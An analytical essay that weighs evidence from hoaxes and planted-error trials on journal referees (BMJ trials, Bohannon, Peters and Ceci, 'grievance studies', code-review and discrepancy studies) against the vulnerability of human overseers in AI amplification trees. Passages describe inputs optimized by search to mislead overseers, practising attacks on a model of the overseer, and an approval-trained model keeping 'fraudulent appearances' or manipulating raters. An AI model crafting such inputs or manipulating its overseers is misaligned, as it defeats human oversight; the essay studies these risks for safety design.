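# How far hoaxes on journal referees bear on overseers in AI amplification trees

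## Referees, overseers and the evidence from hoaxes

In peer review, an academic journal sends a submitted paper to outside experts, called referees, before deciding whether to publish it. People sometimes test referees with hoaxes, which are papers written to be worthless or altered to contain known errors. Referees have often let such papers through.

These episodes interest people who work on AI safety because some plans for training AI systems rely on human judgement in a similar way. One of these plans uses an amplification tree, which answers a hard question by splitting it into smaller questions, answering each separately and combining the answers. The overseer is the person, or the model trained to imitate that person, who answers or judges one question in the tree. The inference from the hoaxes is that overseers will pass inputs designed to mislead them, because experts passed nonsense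 papers in their own field.

The strength of this analogy depends on why the referees failed. It may be that people cannot reliably tell a sound argument from a careful imitation, in which case overseers have the same weakness. But if the referees failed because they were unpaid, busy and had no reason to be suspicious, a designer could pay overseers, give them more time and warn them. One reason to expect overseers to do worse than referees is that a hoaxer writes one paper and gets a few tries with it, while an AI system may be able to try thousands of versions of an argument. The record of hoaxes could therefore overstate or understate an overseer's vulnerability.

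### What a journal asks of a referee

In *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) describes peer review as critical assessment by experts who are usually not on the journal's staff. An editor may reject a paper without sending it out for review. Otherwise, the editor chooses the referees, gives them the relevant material and makes the decision. Under the ICMJE's rules, the editor need not follow the referees' advice, favourable or unfavourable, and can still reject a paper after accepting it if concerns arise about its integrity.

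The referee agrees a deadline, reads the paper and writes a report for its authors. Many journals also ask for a recommendation to accept, revise or reject. Mayden (2012), in *Peer Review*, notes that the work is traditionally unpaid and lists quality, accuracy, relevance and novelty as the things that referees assess. So when a journal prints a hoax, the editor has failed, but the referees may not have, because publication alone does not establish what they advised.

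Mayden's list does not include the authors' honesty. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a charity that advises journals, says in its *Ethical Guidelines for Peer Reviewers* (2017) that peer review depends to a large extent on trust. It tells referees who suspect misconduct to contact the editor and says "do not attempt to investigate on your own". Referees may not approach the authors without the journal's permission, and they should find out beforehand whether the journal expects them to review raw data. In separate advice to editors, COPE warns that peer review often fails to detect misconduct.

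A House of Commons committee came to a similar view in UK Parliament's *Research integrity*, repeating its predecessor's finding that peer review is "not designed to systematically identify fraud or misconduct", though it sometimes does so. Elizabeth Wager, a witness, explained that conventional reviewers do not examine raw data and so cannot catch most fabrication. In Times Higher Education's *Valuing research rectitude*, Richard Smith, a former editor of the *BMJ*, gives the example that if a paper reports 200 patients, referees and editors assume that there were 200 patients. Goodstein (2007) argues in *Fair trial by one's peers?* that referees naturally accept what authors report, and that peer review is not meant to catch fraud.

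Referees also have reasons to keep quiet. The historian Melinda Baldwin, interviewed in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Fraud and Peer Review* (2022), points out that the editor knows who wrote each report, and that referees, especially junior scientists, may fear looking petty or malicious if they allege fraud. A referee who suspects fraud might write only that the conclusions are unconvincing. Her example of a failure of peer review is "When Contact Changes Minds", a political science paper that passed review at *Science*. Its problems emerged only when a graduate student tried to replicate the survey methods. Most of his mentors and colleagues had discouraged him from looking so closely at the data.

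Baldwin could not think of a documented case in which referees had uncovered fraud before publication. Several readers of the interview, including editors, replied that they had seen it happen. They mentioned duplicated images, invented references, and referees' questions that led co-authors to examine a colleague's data. These anecdotes don't establish how often referees catch fraud, but they point to a bias in the evidence. Journals deal confidentially with the frauds they catch, while the ones they miss become public, so nobody can use famous scandals to calculate how often referees fail.

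### How an amplification tree works

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification, a training method for tasks that a single person can neither perform nor judge. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a collection of servers and routers. A person splits this task into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two might interact. Further splitting leads to questions as small as whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. The answers then pass back up the tree. Verdicts on log lines contribute to an answer about the servers, and the person with the original question, who may never see a log file, writes a plan based on the three subanswers.

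Using people for every question in a large tree would be far too slow, so the method includes distillation, which means training a model to reproduce the answers of a slower system, here the tree. Christiano and colleagues call the human expert H and the model in training X. Four processes run in parallel:

1. H answers sample questions by posing subquestions to X and combining its replies, and the system records each of H's decisions.
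2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to predict what H would do.
3. H′ takes over H's role and, with X answering the subquestions, produces a large stock of questions and answers.
4. X learns from this stock to give the final answers directly.

At first X answers at random, so H can answer only questions that need no help. X learns those answers. H can then split slightly harder questions into pieces that X can manage, X learns from the results, and the range of questions they can answer grows. If all goes well, X ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of H, and the designers discard the tree.

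The 2018 experiments covered five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network of points. X learned them almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, but a hand-written algorithm played the part of H, the human overseer. OpenAI said that using an actual human would introduce complications and that it had not yet done so. The experiments therefore provide no evidence on how easily a human overseer makes mistakes.

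Discussions of the method often refer to an ideal version called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". On the podcast AXRP (2021), Beth Barnes described it as how a person would answer if they could put subquestions to copies of themselves, who could consult further copies, and so on. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, writes Amp(M) for a human answering a question with access to a model M. Repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M) pushes it towards HCH, the point where M = Amp(M). Reaching that point would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time, so HCH is the training's target and nobody could build it.

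The overseer changes during the process. H, a living person, is the overseer while making the records. H′ takes over when the system generates training data, but the designers must keep returning to H for new examples because X's answers change during training. After distillation, X answers on its own without a separate overseer. In HCH, the same person is at every point of the tree. Hubinger also gives the overseer an inspection role, in which a human with access to an earlier version of the model checks the current one for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour.

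### Kinds of bad input, and two error rates

An optimized input is a question, argument or answer that a person or a training process selected because it gets a certain response from the overseer. It is an attack if it makes the overseer answer badly in a way that serves whatever produced the input, or that breaks the tree. In the network example, an intruder might make the log line that records a break-in look like routine maintenance, so that the overseer who reads it sees nothing wrong.

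Optimized inputs can also come from the model in training. In the 2018 experiments, X only learned to imitate answers and was not rewarded for winning approval. But Christiano and colleagues expect many important applications to turn the tree's judgements into a reward for X to maximize. They warn in the same paper that an agent trained to maximize users' reported satisfaction may keep up "fraudulent appearances" or manipulate users into giving high ratings. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive, since training strengthens whatever earns approval.

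Bad inputs have different origins, and success against one kind is weak evidence of success against another. Journals publish many honest mistakes, which are errors that their authors did not notice. The Commons committee heard about Statcheck, a program that recalculates the statistics reported in psychology papers. It found at least one problem in half of the papers it assessed, and in one paper in eight it found an inconsistency that may have affected the conclusion. A planted error may look just like an honest mistake, but the experimenter who put it there knows where it is and can count how many referees find it.

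A nonsense paper is worthless throughout but written to resemble real work in the field. It is a mildly optimized input, because the hoaxer chooses the topic and jargon with referees in mind. An input found by search is much more heavily selected. A person or training process has tried many candidates on the overseer, or on a model of the overseer, and kept one that worked, so any flaw it contains is one that this overseer tends to miss. Hoaxes on journals provide evidence about planted errors and nonsense papers, but the worry about overseers is mostly about inputs found by search.

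Two rates describe how well a checker, whether referee or overseer, performs:

- miss rate = bad inputs let through ÷ all bad inputs
- false alarm rate = sound inputs wrongly flagged ÷ all sound inputs

Suppose a checker sees 100 items, of which 20 are bad. If she lets 5 of the bad ones through and flags 8 of the 80 sound ones, her miss rate is 25% and her false alarm rate is 10%. Both rates matter, because a checker who rejected everything would have a miss rate of zero but would also reject all 80 sound items. A hoaxer who submits only worthless papers can measure misses but not false alarms. A journal that rejects most submissions may also have a low miss rate even if nobody spots the flaws in the hoax papers.

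### The conditions side by side

The table compares a referee's usual conditions with an overseer's. In the last column, "designer" marks a condition that the system's builders can choose, and "scheme" marks one that follows from splitting questions and training models to imitate the answers.

| Condition | Referee | Overseer | Set by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation of good faith | Presumes that the authors are honest | Can start from suspicion | Designer |
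| Warning (that an input may be a deliberate attempt to mislead) | General advice to report irregularities; normally no alert about a particular paper | Can come with every question | Designer |
| Briefing (on what known attacks or errors look like) | Varies; some referees start with no guidance | Can include training on known attacks | Designer |
| Pay | Traditionally none | Wages, possibly with a bonus for each attack found | Designer |
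| Time | A deadline agreed with the journal | A budget for each question | Designer, within the limits of cost |
| Access to material | The paper and its supplements, seldom the raw data | Small parts of the material, where the whole is too large for one person | Scheme; the designer decides what an overseer may look up |
| Size of the item | A whole paper | One question and its subanswers | Scheme; the designer decides how small |
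| Number of attempts against the checker | One submission and its revisions; a rejected author can try another journal | Possibly very many, if an attacker can use H′ or a similar model for practice | Scheme; the designer can restrict access to the model |
| Independence of checkers | Separate experts, where the journal uses more than one, and an editor | Often copies of one person's judgement | Scheme; the designer can recruit several people |
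| Power to reject | Recommends rejection; the editor decides | Can return "inconclusive" if the rules allow it | Designer |

Most of the conditions marked "designer" could put an overseer in a better position than a referee, but a designer has to pay for them. Journals face a similar decision. The Commons committee heard that checking a paper's images for manipulation by hand costs between $20 and $30, and that some publishers doubt this is worth the money. A tree may contain a great many small questions, so even a cheap check on each one adds up. H′ reduces the cost by standing in for the human, but it can only be as careful as H was in the recorded examples. Hubinger bases part of his case for HCH on the designers' control over what the people in the tree do, though he accepts that those people might still follow a bad policy, by accident or on purpose.

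The number of attempts is harder for a designer to control, because the scheme requires a model, H′, that predicts the responses of the overseer, H. An author who wants to know how a referee will react has to submit the paper and wait for the report. Anyone with access to H′ could test many versions of an argument, and H would not know about the ones that failed.

Referees and overseers also differ in the help they receive. The ICMJE requires referees to ask the journal's permission before using AI in a review, and The Publication Plan's *ICMJE Recommendations 2026 update* (2026) lists a new section on AI use by authors, editors and reviewers among this year's changes. An overseer has AI assistance from the start, since X answers the subquestions. That help may expose flaws that an unaided referee would miss. But much of what the overseer reads then comes from the model in training, and if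 designers reward X for approval, its answers become optimized inputs themselves.

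## Establishing what a study of referees measured

Some of the most detailed figures on what referees miss come from experiments at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. Researchers there planted errors in papers, sent the papers to the journal's own referees and counted how many errors the referees reported. On average the referees reported roughly a quarter to a third of the errors. That figure depends on what the referees knew, what the journal asked of them and what the researchers counted as a failure, so anyone applying it to an overseer has to establish those things first.

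### The *BMJ* training trial

In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues tested whether a short course makes referees better at reviewing. Of the 1,256 *BMJ* referees they considered, 609 (48%) agreed to take part. The researchers chose three published papers, each describing a randomised controlled trial of a way to organise clinical work. They removed the authors' names, changed the titles and planted 14 errors in each paper, nine major and five minor.

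Every referee assessed the first paper before the training, which was a form of briefing. One group then spent a day at a workshop on what *BMJ* editors want from a report and how to appraise a randomised trial. Another group received a package of similar material to work through at home, and a control group received nothing. The second paper followed two to three months after the training, and the third about six months after that.

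The papers arrived in the journal's usual style, with its standard guidance and a request to reply within three weeks. However, the researchers did not pay the referees, and told them that the papers were part of a study but not that someone might have tampered with the papers. Some referees searched the literature and found the original articles. They either assumed that a published paper must be good or realised what had happened and looked harder for errors.

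On the first paper, the referees found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, missing 71%. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) analysed the errors further in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, and give averages of 2.71 and 3.0 for the second and third papers, with the three groups combined. Between 418 and 522 referees assessed each paper, according to Houghton's (2022) summary in *Keep calm and carry on*. The referees found about one in five of the minor errors.

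Referees varied widely around these averages. On the first paper, they found an average of 2.58 errors, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Some errors were also much easier to notice than others. In all three papers, referees most often noticed biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns people to treatments. They were worse at noticing errors about the study's context. The 71% miss rate is therefore an average over easy and hard errors, and a different selection of errors would have produced a different rate.

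Training made a modest difference. The table gives the average number of major errors that referees found in the two papers that followed the training, with the miss rate in brackets.

| | Control group | Workshop | Home study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second paper | 2.13 (76%) | 2.96 (67%) | 3.14 (65%) |
| Third paper | 2.71 (70%) | 3.18 (65%) | 3.37 (63%) |

On the second paper, the home-study group found about one more error than the control group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.37), and the workshop group found 0.83 more than the control group. On the third paper, these gaps shrank to 0.66 and 0.47 and were no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for referees' first scores and multiple comparisons.

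Houghton describes the result as no significant improvement, which leaves out the gain on the second paper. The trained referees found slightly more errors in the third paper than in the second, and the gap narrowed because the control group improved by more, so the narrower gap does not show that the trained referees had forgotten their training. Practice may have helped the controls, or the third paper may have been easier. We cannot distinguish between these explanations, because everyone read the papers in the same order.

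Two editors also scored each report for quality on a five-point scale. The researchers had decided beforehand that a difference of 0.4 would matter to an editor. On the second paper the home-study group scored 0.29 above the controls and the workshop group 0.16, so neither reached that threshold. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, later examined ten studies of training for referees and similarly concluded that training may slightly improve their ability to detect errors.

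The people in the trial were probably not typical referees. About half of those approached did not join, and some who joined dropped out after the first paper. The dropouts had found fewer major errors than the people who stayed (2.11 against 2.67), so the later averages come from a group that was already better at finding them. Schroter and colleagues also suspect that some people in the home-study group never opened the package and then ignored the second paper, which would mean that the home-study results partly reflect who remained.

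It is hard to say whether knowing they were in a study made referees try harder, because someone would examine their work, or less hard, because no real author was waiting for a decision. Schroter and colleagues mention both possibilities and point out that either would affect all three groups alike, so the comparison between groups would still be valid. The 71% could still be biased, though, and that is the figure people are likely to apply to overseers.

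### Did it matter that referees knew about the study?

An earlier trial at the *BMJ* offers some evidence on this. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) tested whether referees do better when they cannot see the authors' names or when they have to sign their reports. They took a paper that the journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 referees, of whom 221 (53%) replied. On average, those who replied commented on about two of the eight weaknesses. Richard Smith, then the journal's editor, reported in an editorial, *Peer review: reform or revolution?* (1997), that no referee spotted more than five of the errors and 16% spotted none.

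Most of these referees also knew that they were in a study. The researchers randomly divided them into five groups and kept only the fifth unaware, sending it the paper in the journal's usual manner. The fourth and fifth groups otherwise worked under the same conditions, seeing the authors' names and leaving their reports unsigned. Everyone read the same paper, so comparing these two groups should isolate the effect of knowing about the study.

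Godlee and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the groups. Their summary of the results combines the fourth and fifth groups into a single average of 1.9 weaknesses, so it doesn't show how far apart the two were. The groups were also small, with about 44 reports each if the replies divided evenly, so the study could easily have missed a real difference of half a weakness.

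van Rooyen, Godlee and Evans (1998) compared informed and uninformed referees on a larger scale. They took 527 consecutive submissions to the *BMJ*, sent each to two referees, and left some of the referees uninformed that a study was taking place. They report no apparent Hawthorne effect, which means that people did not seem to behave differently because they knew that someone was studying them. But these were genuine submissions without planted errors, so the researchers measured the quality of the reports and could not count misses.

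The difference between the detection rates in the two planted-error trials, 25% for Godlee's referees and 29% for Schroter's, doesn't measure the effect of knowing, partly because four of Godlee's five groups knew too. The trials also used different papers with different errors, and one error can be much easier to spot than another. In the training trial, the control group's detection rate rose by about six points between the second paper and the third, although nobody had trained them or told them anything new. A gap of four points between different papers could easily arise in the same way.

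The two trials establish that referees who know about a study can still miss most of the planted errors. They leave open what would happen if an experimenter told referees to expect deliberate faults.

### Errors listed and verdicts given

A referee can miss most of the errors in a paper and still give the right advice about it. Schroter and colleagues considered the papers in the training trial so poor that rejection was the most appropriate recommendation. On the second paper, referees in the control group missed 76% of the major errors, but 76% of the group recommended rejection. Referees in the home-study group missed 65% of the major errors, and 92% of the group recommended rejection. In the workshop group, 84% recommended rejection.

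The gap arises because one serious flaw is enough to reject a paper. An editor needs only the verdict to make that decision, but an author who hopes to repair the paper needs a full list of its flaws. An overseer might need either, depending on whether her task is to reject a bad answer or to find which part of it is wrong.

Some referees may also have noticed more than they wrote down. Schroter and colleagues accept that referees may have stopped looking once they had enough to condemn the paper. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, says in a letter to Times Higher Education that she did much the same in an earlier experiment, without knowing it was one. Her account matches the Godlee trial, in which no referee found more than five of the eight planted errors, although she repeats a figure of 300 referees and the trial had 420. She recalls telling the *BMJ* that the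 paper would probably never be publishable, listing three fatal flaws and offering to look more closely if the journal wanted a fuller report, which it never requested.

If the three flaws were among the eight planted ones, the researchers would have recorded Greenhalgh as missing five, a miss rate of 63%, although her verdict was as firm as a referee's can be. She is sure that many others would have done the same. She sees refereeing as a matter of interpretation and judgement, and objects that the journal's staff treated it as a technical task of spotting errors.

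Her letter is one person's recollection, and stopping early cannot explain all of the unreported errors. Referees who did not recommend rejection had no reason to stop after a few fatal flaws, yet in the 2008 analysis they listed fewer errors than those who did. Over 60% of the rejecting referees identified the biased randomisation, compared with less than 40% of the others. Even among the referees who stayed in the trial, 30% did not recommend rejecting the first paper. Those referees seem to have missed the errors, and most of the 16% in Godlee's trial who mentioned none very likely missed them too.

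Neither trial included a sound paper, so we can't tell how many of the rejections were due to the planted errors. If 60% of the control group would have recommended rejecting the second paper without its planted errors, those errors would account for only 16 points of the 76% who rejected it. Trained referees may have rejected more often because they saw more errors, or because a day spent on the faults of clinical trials made them harsher towards every paper. The researchers could have separated these effects by sending the unaltered originals to another group.

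Godlee and colleagues found that referees who could not see the authors' names noted about as many weaknesses as those who could, but were less likely to recommend rejection (odds ratio 0.5, confidence interval 0.3 to 1.0). The difference is only just distinguishable from chance. If it is real, it is further evidence that something other than the number of weaknesses referees find can influence their recommendations.

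### Papers sent to journals under false names

The *BMJ* researchers could read every referee's report, whereas a hoaxer may have only the journal's decision. A single successful hoax, such as the nonsensical paper that the physicist Alan Sokal placed in a cultural studies journal in 1996, also doesn't give a failure rate. Three larger projects come closer, though each measured something different.

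#### Bohannon's cancer papers

John Bohannon, a reporter for *Science*, wrote a computer program that generated hundreds of versions of a fake paper. Each claimed that a molecule from a lichen inhibits the growth of a cancer cell, and only the names of the molecule, lichen and cell changed. According to Retraction Watch's *Science reporter spoofs hundreds of open access journals with fake papers* (2013), he meant the paper's errors to be so grave that a competent referee would easily see it was unpublishable. He sent the versions to 304 open-access publishers, whose journals are free to read. By the time *Science* went to press, 157 journals had accepted the paper, 98 had rejected it and 20 were still considering it. The other 29 appeared to be defunct.

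Among the journals that reached a decision, 62% accepted the paper. Bohannon counted any acceptance by a journal as a success, whether or not a referee had read the paper. His choice of journals also matters, because he took 137 of the 304 publishers, or 45%, from a list of possible predatory publishers, which collect fees from authors and do little or no checking. Of these 137, 16 also appeared in a respectable directory. Journals published by Elsevier, Wolters Kluwer and Sage accepted the paper too, so the failures were not confined to obscure firms.

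One editor's response shows that a journal may accept a flawed paper for reasons other than failing to notice its errors. Bohannon, writing as the fictitious author, told the editor of the *Journal of Biochemical and Pharmacological Research* that the paper was fatally flawed and should be retracted. The editor replied that a correction would do. By contrast, *PLOS ONE* asked about the missing information on the treatment of animals before sending the paper for review, and rejected it two weeks later on scientific grounds. No other journal raised the ethical problem, according to a passage from Bohannon's article that a reader posted under the Retraction Watch report.

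Bohannon had no comparison group of subscription journals. He told Retraction Watch that he had considered one, but that they usually take months to decide and sometimes more than a year. His figures therefore describe the decisions of a particular group of open-access journals in 2013, and cannot be used to calculate a miss rate for referees.

#### Peters and Ceci's resubmissions

Peters and Ceci (1982), in *Peer-review practices of psychological journals*, did nearly the opposite of a hoax. They took 12 articles by researchers at prestigious American departments, one from each of 12 well-regarded psychology journals, and replaced the authors' names and affiliations with invented ones such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential". They then resubmitted each article to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier.

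Of the 38 editors and referees who handled the articles, three recognised a resubmission. That left nine articles to go through review, and the journals rejected eight. Sixteen of the 18 referees advised against publication, often citing serious methodological flaws. The 8% who "detected" something noticed that the journal had already printed the article, so that figure doesn't measure how well editors and referees could find errors.

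The experiment does not show whether the articles were sound and the rejections were false alarms, or the flaws were real and the first referees had missed them or thought them tolerable, because nobody independently established how good the articles were. It also does not show whether the unknown institutions counted against the authors, because Peters and Ceci did not send a second set under prestigious names.

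The rejections are less surprising given that these journals normally rejected about 80% of submissions. If each of the nine articles had an independent 80% chance of rejection, at least eight would be rejected about 44% of the time. The referees may have treated the articles like any other submission. That is still uncomfortable for peer review, since previous publication apparently did not predict a better result, but it is a finding about how consistent referees' decisions are. It also shows why a high rejection rate does not prove that referees have recognised bad work.

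#### The "grievance studies" papers

Helen Pluckrose, James Lindsay and Peter Boghossian spent a year writing papers for journals in gender studies and related fields. In *Academic Grievance Studies and the Corruption of Scholarship* (Areo, 2018), they explained that they believed these fields put a political worldview ahead of rigour and wanted stronger evidence of it. Phipps (2018) relays their results in *What the 'grievance studies' hoax is really about*. Journals had accepted seven of the 20 papers and published four of those. Another seven were unresolved when the project became public, and the three writers had retired the remaining six.

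The number accepted is clear, but the number rejected is not, because a retired paper is one that the authors gave up on, possibly after several journals had turned it down, and some of the papers still in play might have been accepted later. The acceptance rate is 35% across all 20 papers, or 54% excluding those still in play, but neither figure is the chance that a given referee would approve a given paper.

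Lindsay and his co-authors also changed their method. Cole (2021) recounts in *The Grievance Studies Affair; One Funeral at a Time* that they first wrote meaningless papers, which they failed to publish, and then got papers accepted by imitating the existing literature more closely. They later argued that this second group were not hoaxes, though they had publicly called the project one. The early failures are important for judging referees because they suggest that the journals could recognise outright nonsense but had more trouble with a good imitation.

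Cole's main objection is that the authors never checked whether their ideas were absurd. He and a colleague showed 400 adults a short description of one idea, "fat bodybuilding", in which people would display fat bodies as bodybuilders display muscle. Only 9.8% called it ludicrous, and most agreed with it. This survey has limits too, since members of the public are not referees and the description left out some of the paper's stranger claims. But if it is debatable whether a paper is worthless, accepting it is not a clear miss.

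Five of the 20 papers contained invented data. One reported observations of dogs in three city parks. Lindsay and his co-authors called it preposterous because it involved inspecting 10,000 dogs over 1,000 hours, but Cole replies that this is only ten dogs an hour. He also thinks the data greatly improved the papers' chances, since three of the seven acceptances were for empirical papers. That would mean three acceptances out of five with data and four out of 15 without. With so few papers, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in five, so Cole's explanation is plausible but unproven.

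### Were the referees unwarned, unpaid and reluctant to reject?

One explanation for why hoaxes succeed is that referees have no warning, are unpaid and seldom reject a paper. The studies support some of this.

None of the researchers or hoaxers warned the referees. Cole contrasts referees with border officers, whose job is to look for forged passports. Some of the *BMJ* referees knew about a study, and a few in the training trial worked out that the paper was corrupt, but the published averages do not separate those few from the rest. Measuring how much a proper warning helps would require experiments that vary the warning.

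*Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* confirms that most referees work without reward, but the *BMJ* may have been an exception. Schroter and colleagues list the lack of payment among their trial's departures from the journal's standard process, which suggests that the journal usually paid its referees something. In that case, the trial's referees had slightly worse terms than usual. None of these studies compared paid referees with unpaid ones, so they provide no estimate of how much difference pay makes.

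Referees generally reject a large share of papers. Most referees in the training trial recommended rejection, and the journals that Peters and Ceci chose turned down four submissions in five. *Does peer review identify the best papers* reports even lower acceptance rates at two political science journals, 9.6% at the *American Journal of Political Science* and 8.9% at *International Studies Quarterly*. Editors make many of these rejections before a referee sees the paper. In 2014, they turned away 20.7% of submissions at the first journal and 46.2% at the second. Even so, these figures imply that the journals accepted only about 12% and 17% of the papers that went to referees.

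Bohannon's journals were very different, accepting 62% of the papers they decided on. A hoax accepted by such a journal may not have been challenged at all, while one accepted by a journal with a 9% acceptance rate has passed a review that most genuine papers fail.

The table lists each study's conditions and results. "Usual terms" means the referees worked under the journal's normal arrangement.

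| Study | Who checked | Knew of a study? | Pay | Material | Errors missed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schroter and colleagues, training trial | Volunteers among *BMJ* referees | Yes | None | Three papers, each with nine major and five minor planted errors | 71% of major errors before training | On the second paper, 76% of controls and 84% to 92% of trained referees advised rejection |
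| Godlee and colleagues | 221 *BMJ* referees | Four groups yes, one no | Unclear | One paper with eight planted weaknesses | About 75% | Rejection less likely when names were hidden |
| van Rooyen and colleagues | *BMJ* referees, two per paper | Some yes, some no | Unclear | Genuine submissions | Not measured | No significant difference between groups |
| Bohannon, as told by Retraction Watch | Editors, and referees where the journal used them | No | Usual terms | Versions of one fatally flawed paper, sent to 304 publishers | Not measured | 157 accepted, 98 rejected, 49 without a decision |
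| Peters and Ceci | 38 editors and referees in psychology | No | Usual terms | 12 published articles under invented names | Not measured; three people recognised a resubmission | Eight of nine rejected |
| "Grievance studies" papers, as told by Phipps and Cole | Editors and referees in gender studies and related fields | No | Usual terms | 20 papers, five with invented data | Not measured | Seven accepted, seven in play, six retired |

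## Allowing for warning, briefing and pay

The hoaxes don't show how much a warning or a fee helps, because none of the hoaxers varied either one. Better evidence comes from studies of other people who check for errors or deceit, including programmers, readers of clinical trials, airport security officers and people judging whether a speaker is lying.

After a warning, a checker may get better at telling bad inputs from sound ones, or she may just flag more of both. Either change lowers her miss rate, but the second helps an amplification tree much less, because somebody has to deal with the false alarms.

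### Developers told to look for security flaws

Before new code goes into a program, another developer often reads it, which is called code review. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested whether developers find more security flaws when asked to look for them. They gave 150 people, most of them software engineers, the same 160 lines of code for registering users on a website.

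The code contained two planted errors. One could copy a user's email address and unencrypted password into a log file when the database failed. The other was the use of MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break quickly, to protect passwords.

The researchers randomly divided the developers into four groups. The control group reviewed the code without special instructions. Another group learned that the researchers were interested in security and read a definition of a software vulnerability. The other two groups received the same instruction and a checklist, either a general one with 22 items or a tailored one with the seven items that applied to this code.

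| Group | Developers | Found the logged password | Found the weak algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security instruction | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Security instruction | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Instruction and general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Instruction and tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The paper prints 61% for the last figure in the table, but 28 of 41 is 68%.

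The instruction raised the probability of finding an error 4.4 times. Counting both errors together, the control group found 8 of a possible 66 (12%) and the group with only the instruction found 44 of 82 (54%), so the miss rate fell from 88% to 46%. Braz and colleagues say in their abstract that the probability of detection increased eight times, but that figure is an odds ratio. The odds rose from 8:58 to 44:38, or about 8.4 times.

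This is still a very large effect for a sentence or two of instruction, but it may be somewhat inflated. Of the 522 people who opened the experiment, 357 left before the end, and the researchers excluded another 15. If developers who struggled to find security flaws were more likely to quit when they had been asked to look for them, the instructions would seem more effective than they were.

Some control developers may also have stopped after finding one error, as some of the *BMJ*'s referees probably did. To allow for this, Braz and colleagues repeated the analysis as if everyone who found one error had found both. Even on that assumption, only eight of the 33 control developers would have found both, and the instruction still made a significant difference.

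The developers learned from the instruction only what kind of problem to look for, and nobody told them that someone might have tampered with the code. The instruction was therefore closer to a very short briefing than to the kind of warning that matters most for overseers.

The participants' explanations suggest that the instruction worked by changing the task they were trying to do. Several people in the control group said they had concentrated on other things, such as the structure and readability of the code, and three thought that finding the flaw was not their responsibility.

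Referees would probably gain less from a similar instruction. The *BMJ*'s referees were already looking for weaknesses in a trial's methods, which is largely what the researchers had planted, and they still missed 71% of the major errors. Telling them to look for such weaknesses would have added little. Asking them to consider whether the data were real might help more, since referees normally take that on trust.

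### Why the checklists added so little

Neither checklist produced a significant further improvement, although both had items that pointed to the planted errors. The groups were too small to rule out a moderate benefit. On the weak algorithm, for example, the group with the tailored checklist did seven points better than the group with only the instruction, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −13 to +28 points.

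Some developers ignored the checklist or read it only after they had finished. Others used it but didn't know enough to answer its questions. One developer with a checklist missed the weak algorithm, MD5, having considered it a good choice. Lack of knowledge was also the reason developers gave most often for missing this error when they had only the instruction.

Research on referees has found similar results. Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, combined the results of randomised trials at medical journals. Training did not improve referees' reports, and checklists did not improve the final papers. Adding a statistician to the referees improved the final papers by 0.58 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.98).

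These trials measured the quality of reports and papers, not the number of errors caught. Only two tested checklists, and only two tested an extra statistician. Still, they suggest that a designer would do better to recruit overseers who know the subject than to write a checklist for overseers who don't.

### Readers told to look for contradictions

People can also miss nearly everything even when told exactly what to look for. In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) gave 260 people a published report on a stem cell treatment for heart failure and asked them to check its tables and figures for discrepancies, which they defined as statements or results that cannot all be true.

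The report contained at least 39 discrepancies. One table gave 18.1% for a group of 200 patients, which is impossible because each patient accounts for half a percentage point. Elsewhere, patients who had died appeared to return for check-ups.

On average, the readers missed 95.3% of the discrepancies, and 62% of readers found none. Even the most often noticed discrepancy was missed by 82% of readers. The best reader found 26, so the task was not hopeless, but only 30 people found more than a tenth of the total.

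Half of the readers were medical students. Among readers who recorded their time, the typical reader spent 20 minutes on the task. Experience and time helped only a little. Readers who had published research and spent at least the median time still found only 11.5% of the discrepancies.

The study had no group without the instruction, so we can't tell whether the instruction helped. Many readers did not follow it. Only 30% later described searching both main tables for discrepancies. Others said they had compared the two groups of patients or thought about the conclusions, as they might when reading any paper. A designer could avoid some of this by asking overseers to check something specific, such as whether each percentage is possible for the number of patients, and requiring them to record the result.

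People who practise this kind of search can do much better. For *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports*, three scientists each checked 100 trial reports for discrepancies. They and a senior colleague found 479. The published breakdown implies that the three scientists each found about 46% of these on average, though they typically spent only 23 minutes on a report. The comparable figure for the readers in Cole's study was 4.7%.

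That comparison somewhat overstates how well the scientists did, because nobody knows how many discrepancies all four of them missed, and the reports were different. But a tenfold gap in about the same amount of time still suggests that an overseer who does one kind of check repeatedly could be far better at it than an ordinary reader with the same instruction.

### Better judgement or more alarms

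Neither Braz nor Cole reported how often people flagged something that was actually sound. Without that number, we can't say how much of an improvement comes from better judgement. Signal detection theory, a framework that psychologists use for decisions of this kind, separates two things that affect a checker's miss rate. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, explain them in the context of searching images:

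- Sensitivity is how well a person can tell targets from everything else. For an overseer, it is the ability to tell bad inputs from sound ones.
- The criterion is how much evidence a person needs before reporting a target. An overseer with a low criterion is readier to flag an input.

The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of bad inputs flagged) − z(share of sound inputs flagged)

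Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the centre of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A d′ of zero means the checker flags bad inputs and sound ones at the same rate, so her flags carry no information about which are which.

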